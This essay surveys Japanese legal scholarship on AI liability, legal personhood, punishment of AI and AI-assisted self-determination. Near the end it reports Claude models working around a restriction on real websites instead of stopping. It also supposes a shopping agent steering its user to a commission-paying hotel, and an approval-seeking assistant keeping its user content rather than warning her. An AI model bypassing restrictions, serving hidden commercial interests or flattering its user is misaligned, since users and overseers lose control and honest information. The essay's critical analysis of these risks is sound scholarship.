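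Ohya raises the objection that an AI feels no pain, so punishing it may not satisfy the victim's wish for retribution. The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum had answered this objection long before, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), an early contribution to the debate. He argued that a company has no concept of pain either, yet criminal law can punish it. Nakagawa summarises both the objection and the reply.

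Ohya's outline could support the same reply. He notes that lawyers once explained the punishment of companies as strict liability for what other people did, but later accepted that a company can itself act and therefore commit crimes. He then asks whether the law on harm caused by AI could consist mainly of fines, as a way to spread the loss across society. He also mentions libertarians who would abolish punishment and leave only damages. However, a fine normally goes to the state, so it spreads the victim's loss only if the state passes the money on.

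Solum's reply shows that a defendant in a criminal case need not be able to suffer, but it is less convincing about why punishment works. A fine on a company leaves less money for its shareholders and may lead to a manager losing her job, so a threat to the company is also a threat to people who can be hurt. The same is true of an AI with an owner, but then the punishment deters the owner, not the AI.

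Abbott and Sarch (2019) think punishing AI could deter others and express condemnation, but they conclude that it is not justified, because it might have serious drawbacks and would require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

### An AI as a breakwater

Nezu has a different reason for wanting AI to be responsible, which is to protect people from punishment. He divides the problem of opaque AI into two parts. The first is that people cannot predict exactly what the system will do. He thinks negligence law can largely cope with this, because Japanese courts require a defendant to have foreseen only the basic course of events, not the precise mechanism. The second is that it may be impossible to establish afterwards what went wrong. Nezu compares this to a textbook case in which two workmen throw tiles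 off a roof and one tile hits a passer-by. Nobody can tell who threw it, so the difficulty is choosing whom to hold responsible.

Prosecutors could fill the gap by holding more manufacturers and users liable, but Nezu, like Ohya, thinks this would defeat the purpose of automation. Nezu would instead use a theoretical fiction that treats the AI as a free and responsible third party between the human and the harm. The AI's responsibility would then protect manufacturers and users from liability.

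To defend the fiction, Nezu only has to show that responsible AI is possible in principle. The main objection, as he sees it, is that a program's decisions are determined, so it could never have acted otherwise. He replies with a case from the philosophy of free will. One man makes a terrible threat to force another to commit a murder, but the second man had already planned the murder and carries it out for his own reasons. He could not have avoided it, since the threat would have worked if he had changed his mind, yet he seems fully responsible because the act was his own. The example shows that being unable to act otherwise does not always excuse someone. It does not show that an AI's acts are its own in the relevant sense, and Nezu does not claim that it does.

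He also denies that a responsible AI must be punished. Reprogramming it might count as punishment, but he thinks this raises the same issues as punishing people for their thoughts or chemically castrating offenders. Courts might also punish machines merely to relieve public anxiety. Nezu recommends waiting to see how the technology develops.

Under the breakwater proposal, if the AI takes the blame and nobody punishes it, criminal law no longer gives the manufacturer any reason to take care in those cases. Ohya's summary does not discuss this problem. The proposal is safer if the manufacturer still has to pay damages.

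### A debtor that does not mind paying

Nakagawa describes three ways to use AI agents, one of which makes the agent itself liable for losses. The user can control the agent closely and take responsibility for what it does, or can buy insurance to cover what it does independently. In the third arrangement, "corporate AI", the agent has at least partial legal personality and pays for losses out of its own assets, so the user does not bear them. Nakagawa expects this arrangement to bring faster payment and more trust in agents with more assets.

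Japanese law already comes close to allowing an AI to be a legal person. According to Okamoto, anyone can set up a foundation with property worth at least 3 million yen, and that property need not be cash, so it could be an AI. The founder would choose the foundation's purpose, so the AI would not need aims of its own. The foundation's assets would be separate from those of the people behind it, which Okamoto regards as the main point of a juridical person. However, a foundation cannot distribute profits, and he doubts there is much demand for a profit-making version when a company can use AI to help run its business. He would rather hold the AI's owner or user liable.

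Having to pay might not make such an AI more careful. None of these writers tests this in this way, so it is an inference from their arguments. An heirless estate owes the dead man's debts and pays them, but nobody expects this to make it more careful about borrowing. An AI with a fund could be a debtor in the same sense. For example, software that steers a car does not drive more slowly because its fund is running low.

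The fund may even make accidents more likely. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented fleet described earlier, which causes ten accidents a year at 10 million yen each, can prevent eight of them with a sensor that costs 60 million yen. It makes the driving system a legal person with a fund of 30 million yen, the law holds only that person liable, and any money left at the end of the year goes back to the manufacturer. Without the sensor, the victims claim 100 million yen but receive only the 30 million in the fund, which the manufacturer loses. With the sensor, the manufacturer loses 80 million yen: 60 million for the sensor and 20 million that the fund pays to the remaining two victims. The manufacturer therefore saves 50 million yen by leaving the sensor out. It has a financial reason to fit the sensor only if the fund holds more than 80 million yen.

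Engineers could instead build a system that tracks its fund and takes fewer risks when a claim might empty it. The system would then respond to a liability rule without feeling anything, which suggests that Ohya's point about vulnerability holds for prison but not for every sanction. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight the system gives to preserving the fund, and the law would have to give that person a reason to decide well. An AGI with projects of its own would be different, because paying damages would leave it less money for them.

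## Autonomy when an AI helps to decide

A sanction deters only someone who can foresee it and act differently. In the 2018 talk, Ohya uses this ability to explain why lawyers divide the world into persons and things. A person can form an intention and carry it out, while a thing has no will of its own, so someone else's will controls it. The law attributes intentions to companies, and it gives children and people with dementia help or supervision for what they cannot do.

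Much of private law depends on this division. Two people can bind each other by contract because both freely agree, but nobody can contract with a piano, so statute has to settle what owning one involves. The division also supports John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may use force only to stop people from harming others. Different things make different people happy, and on this view each person knows best what suits her, so leaving people free should also make them happy. Ohya calls this a marriage of freedom and happiness, and he doubts it still works. People tend to stick with the default option and assume things will go on as before, even though the results of their choices are getting harder to foresee.

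### Firms, governments and data rights

One remedy is to let companies work out what people want and provide it. Ohya compares this with parliament. A student he asks to close the classroom door follows an instruction, but a member of parliament may act on a guess about what voters will come to approve. European politicians abolished the death penalty while polls showed majority opposition, and many Europeans now take abolition for granted. Elections exist because such guesses can be wrong or self-serving. Amazon's recommendations and news apps also rely on guesses, but their owners answer to shareholders, not users. If an app detects Ohya's interest in Keio, it fills his small screen with Keio stories, and news about Waseda University disappears. A reader who never sees the Waseda stories can hardly judge whether the app guessed well.

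Governments could instead steer people gently towards what is good for them, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call a nudge. If a burger comes with salad unless the customer asks for chips, more people will eat salad, and those who want chips can still have them. Ohya worries about who checks the people who set the defaults. He discusses China's personal credit scores, which reward behaviour such as prompt payment, for instance by waiving hotel deposits. He accepts that this is convenient, but objects that citizens cannot vote out a government that claims to anticipate their wishes, a danger that the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called "digital Leninism".

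The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since May 2018, takes the opposite approach and gives people more control by letting them take their personal data out of one service and move to another. Ohya objects that the regulation firmly guarantees only that they get the data back. A Gmail user can retrieve her messages, but not necessarily the tags Gmail added, and no competitor has to accept any of it. Even if the right worked perfectly, she would still have to choose between services she does not understand. In his view, this forces people to be autonomous without ensuring that they end up better off. "Forces" is a little strong, since people can ignore the right, but those who do so stay with the company they already use.

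### A valet who depends on his master

Ohya would make individuals more capable by counting the AI that helps them as part of them. His model is Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories, who manages the life of Bertie Wooster, a rich and rather foolish young man. When a swindler is about to get away with a pearl necklace, Jeeves slips the case out of the man's pocket while helping him with his coat. He does this without warning Bertie, and later explains that it avoided a fuss. Bertie at first tries to prove that he can manage without Jeeves, but gradually gives up and finds this very restful. Ohya asks whether people who live by recommendations have any right to laugh at him.

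An electronic Jeeves would be more capable than its user and look after her happiness. Ohya thinks its help would strengthen her self-determination if she controlled it herself, and he calls this AI-assisted self-determination. She would manage the system that prepares her choices rather than make every choice directly.

He gives three arguments for the idea. The first is a practical need. Companies use standard contracts because tailoring terms to each customer costs too much. Customers cannot really negotiate these terms, which is one justification for consumer protection law. But with enough data and AI, an insurer could write a policy for one customer. Her consent would then look like genuine agreement, so she might lose the protection that goes with standard terms, even though she understood the policy no better. Ohya agrees with Nakagawa that she would need her own AI to check the policy.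 This is a good argument for giving her help, but it does not show that the help is part of her. A human adviser or a stricter statute might protect her just as well.

Ohya argues that the "individual" of modern law was in practice a man with sound judgment and enough property to pay for his mistakes, while his wife and children lived under his protection and control. He regards the end of that arrangement as progress. But he points out that in the typical postwar Japanese family, the husband earned the money and the wife ran the household budget, so each depended on the other, and the husband represented both of them to the outside world. The legal individual was therefore a household, a kind of juridical person, and Ohya asks why a human being with an AI should not be one too.

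This history shows that a legal individual need not be a single human body. It is less reassuring as a model, because the wife had wishes of her own and the law had to start treating her as a separate individual. A shopping program doesn't raise this problem, but if an AGI were owed legal personality for its own sake, making it part of its user's household would repeat the injustice done to wives.

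The remaining support for Ohya's argument is Jeeves's motive. Bertie provides his income and can dismiss him, so Jeeves has good reason to make him happy. Ohya infers that an AI in a similar position would serve its user reliably. But in his account of the necklace, he also says that Jeeves risks dismissal if he tells Bertie something unwelcome. An assistant that depends on its user's approval may therefore learn to keep her contented, even when she would be better off with a warning.

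### Checking and adjusting the assistant

People have long kept part of their memory in notes, and Ohya observes that they still regard decisions based on those notes as their own. He thinks they could hand over attention in the same way. Suppose a shopper decides to boycott a company after a scandal. Without help, she would eventually forget and start buying its products again. An AI could use augmented reality, which adds information to what she sees, to alert her when she picks one up in a convenience store. She might put it back, or buy it because she has no alternative, but the decision is hers either way.

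Ohya then considers an AI that infers a preference the shopper has never stated and may not be fully aware of. He thinks that a choice based on its suggestion is still hers, as long as she has a real opportunity to check what the AI does and adjust it. Jeeves would not meet this condition, since Bertie hears about the necklace only afterwards. The hard cases for AI lie between the shopper's case and Bertie's, such as an assistant that books a hotel overnight and lets its user cancel in the morning.

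Inferred preferences are also harder to check than a boycott. Makoto Usami (宇佐美誠), a philosopher of law at Kyoto University, led a research project on AI and autonomy that ended in March 2025. Its final report describes how targeted advertising and lifestyle advice can make it hard for people to depart from their past choices, in ways they cannot notice. Usami concluded that this hardly violates autonomy on the traditional view, but that a revised view could treat it as hollowing autonomy out. Ohya's shopper can cancel her boycott because she knows about it, but if the AI has inferred without telling her that she likes cheap, familiar brands, she may not know there is anything to change.

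At the end of the talk, Ohya acknowledged that the conflict of interest may return, because hardly anyone can build an AI agent and most people will have to get one from a company. He replied that people would have to oversee only their own agent's behaviour, that the imbalance of power would be smaller than between an individual and a company or state, and that many people already have experience as managers. He claimed only that this problem looked easier to solve than the problems with the other remedies.

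The reply is too optimistic about commercial agents. Suppose an agent books a hotel for 21,000 yen that pays the agent's supplier a 10 percent commission, although an equally good hotel costs 20,000 yen and pays no commission. The user loses 1,000 yen and the supplier gains 2,100. The hotel looks decent to her, and to discover the problem she would have to do the search she had delegated. A ban on commissions would help, as would a right to move everything the agent has learned about her to a competitor. So Ohya's proposal probably needs the data rights that he found inadequate on their own.

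Consumers can now buy agents much like the one he imagined. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes the competition between OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, assistants that complete tasks on their own initiative. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. Some US subscribers can also approve purchases through a wallet in ChatGPT, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

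This kind of approval satisfies Ohya's condition for a single purchase, but OpenAI also advertises help "before you ask". The user can reject an offer that the Dot finds, but she does not see the offers it passed over. JIPDEC warned in April 2026 that agents which learn from past behaviour may act ahead of their users without the users realising it, so that users lose track of what they have delegated. Adjustment can also fail. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

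### Who pays when the pair makes a mistake

Keverenge reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Suppose a Dot emails a builder to accept a quotation of 400,000 yen that its user would have refused. If the user and her AI are one legal individual, she has accepted the quotation and owes the money. This is convenient for the builder, who cannot know what she told the Dot. It also fits the household argument, since the head of the household was supposed to have enough property to pay for mistakes. But Ohya's 2016 objection to user liability applies here too, because a user who has to read every email before the Dot sends it might as well write the emails herself.

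His current research project starts from this difficulty. According to its outline in KAKEN, people can no longer make meaningful decisions without AI, which raises worries about manipulation by others and about responsibility for the results. Ohya states in the outline that grounding responsibility in self-determination cannot solve the problem. He proposes to explore two alternatives, a model in which people organise collectively to resist and a model that treats the individual and the AI as one. He does not explain there how either would work. A consumer cooperative that tested AI agents and bargained with their suppliers might be an example of collective organisation.

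Treating person and AI as one repeats the 2018 idea, but its purpose now seems different. In 2018 it was meant to show that the choice was still the person's own. If self-determination no longer grounds responsibility, the combined unit can instead be the party that bears the loss, whether or not anyone in it really chose the result. That would bring the idea much closer to the 2016 loss-sharing account, though it would still need a reason for putting the loss on this unit and not on the supplier.

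In the 2024 article, Ohya considers a more radical possibility, that modern law was wrong to start from independent individuals. The American philosopher Michael Sandel argues that people's values come partly from the society into which they are born. Feminist writers on the ethics of care, following Carol Gilligan, argue that giving and receiving care is the normal human condition, so it is a mistake to treat people as independent. Japanese specialists in consumer law have been discussing whether everyone, not just children and the elderly, is vulnerable to being led into careless decisions online. Ohya presents these as possible positions and does not commit himself to them.

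If they are right, relying on an AI is not a defect that the law has to account for. But it also becomes harder to justify drawing the line around one person and her AI, because she depends on many other people and companies. In *Transformation of the Concept of Responsibility in Human-Artifacts Networks*, Kiyotaka Naoe (2025) draws the line much more widely. He argues that the traditional idea of autonomy assumes people can predict and control the consequences of their actions, which they cannot do in networks of humans and artefacts. He proposes distributing responsibility unevenly across the network, according to people's roles.

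Others have reached similar positions. Kropp and Renner (2026) argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that humans and machines jointly produce responsible action, and they apply this view to therapy. Kawashima (2019) supports collective responsibility in *Collective responsibility under AI network* and criticises the European proposal to create electronic persons.

In the case of the builder's quotation, Naoe's approach would include the company that supplied the Dot, which Ohya's combined unit leaves out. One of METI's hypothetical cases shows how responsibility might be divided by role. A company that sells online courses uses an AI agent to answer customers. The agent finds a website suggesting that a public subsidy is widely available and tells a customer that her course qualifies, although the company's records show that it does not. The company's liability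 depends partly on whether it built and ran the service properly, for example by passing such questions to a human if the agent was not accurate enough. The developer's liability depends on how it designed the agent and what it explained to the company. METI's guide covers businesses that use AI, so it does not settle what would happen if the customer's own agent had enrolled her.

Dividing responsibility by role seems fairer to users but is harder on victims. METI expects the companies to hold much of the relevant evidence, so an injured person may struggle to prove who did what. Under Ohya's unit, she has one obvious defendant. The two ideas are compatible if she can claim from the user or the user's insurer, who can then recover the money from a supplier whose agent was at fault.

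### What to delegate, and what needs a reason

In the 2024 interview with Suzuki, Ohya says that people now have to make too many decisions. He would leave the less important ones to AI so that people can concentrate on those that need human judgment. The X-ray screening he recommends is one example.

He also approves of the growing use of AI to allocate nursery places. Local authorities give families points for circumstances such as being a single parent or having a job, and families with more points have priority. Matching children to nurseries so that families are as satisfied as possible takes a huge number of calculations. This used to take several officials days, and an AI does it almost at once. Ohya accepts this because people have already fixed the criteria, including how much being a single parent should count, and the AI only works out what follows from them.

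No points table defines a healthy lung, so the case for delegating X-ray screening to an AI rests on the system's accuracy, which somebody has to keep measuring. Japan's tax agency already uses AI to select tax returns for investigation. Ohya points out that such a system might be discriminatory if it took people's occupations into account.

Ohya would not let AI make the final decision on a criminal sentence. He says Japanese courts already have a system that finds similar cases and shows judges the usual range of sentences. But every case has relevant facts that are not in the database, so he wants AI only to assist. This argument is not enough by itself, since a clerk could enter the missing facts.

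A stronger argument comes from the distinction between reasons and causes in Ohya's 2024 article. A cause explains how a judgment came about, while a reason justifies it. Suppose a judge sentences a fraudster to three years in prison. The causes may include a bad night's sleep and her memory of a similar case. Her reasons are that he planned the fraud carefully and chose elderly victims. A court of appeal would want to know whether those reasons justify three years, and it could not tell that from a complete record of her brain activity.

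Ohya wrote in 2024 that AI could not yet supply reasons in this sense. Techniques for explaining AI often only traced how a system had reached its output. AIME, a method that the engineer Takafumi Nakanishi (中西崇文) developed further in Usami's project, calculates how much each input contributed to a result. If it showed that a defendant's age had added a year to his sentence, the court would know a cause but would still have to ask whether age should matter.

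Giving reasons can also mean changing the values behind earlier decisions. American courts had accepted separate schools for black and white children as long as the schools were equal. In 1954, the US Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that separating children by race was itself unconstitutional. A system that only extended the earlier decisions would probably not have reached that result. Ohya suggests that this creative work may remain a human task for now. He adds in a note that the difference would disappear if AI came to create its own values.

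Ohya's 2024 view now needs some revision, because chatbots can write a legal justification on request, and it may be a good one. JIPDEC still noted in April 2026 that AI agents cannot always explain why they made a decision, but that problem mainly concerns the causes of the decision. Under Ohya's distinction between causes and justifications, a justification can be sound even if it does not describe how the AI reached its answer, just as a judge's reasons need not describe her thought processes. The user of a shopping agent, however, needs to know about causes too. "It is quiet and near the station" may be an excellent reason to book a hotel, but to check the agent she must know whether it chose that hotel because of a commission.

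Because of the same distinction, leaving the final decision to a human is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A judge could accept the AI's recommended sentence every time and write convincing reasons for it afterwards. Her judgments would contain the reasons that Ohya asks for, but the AI would in effect be setting the sentences. To find out whether this is happening, a court could have her record a provisional sentence before she sees the AI's recommendation, and then check how often she changes it.
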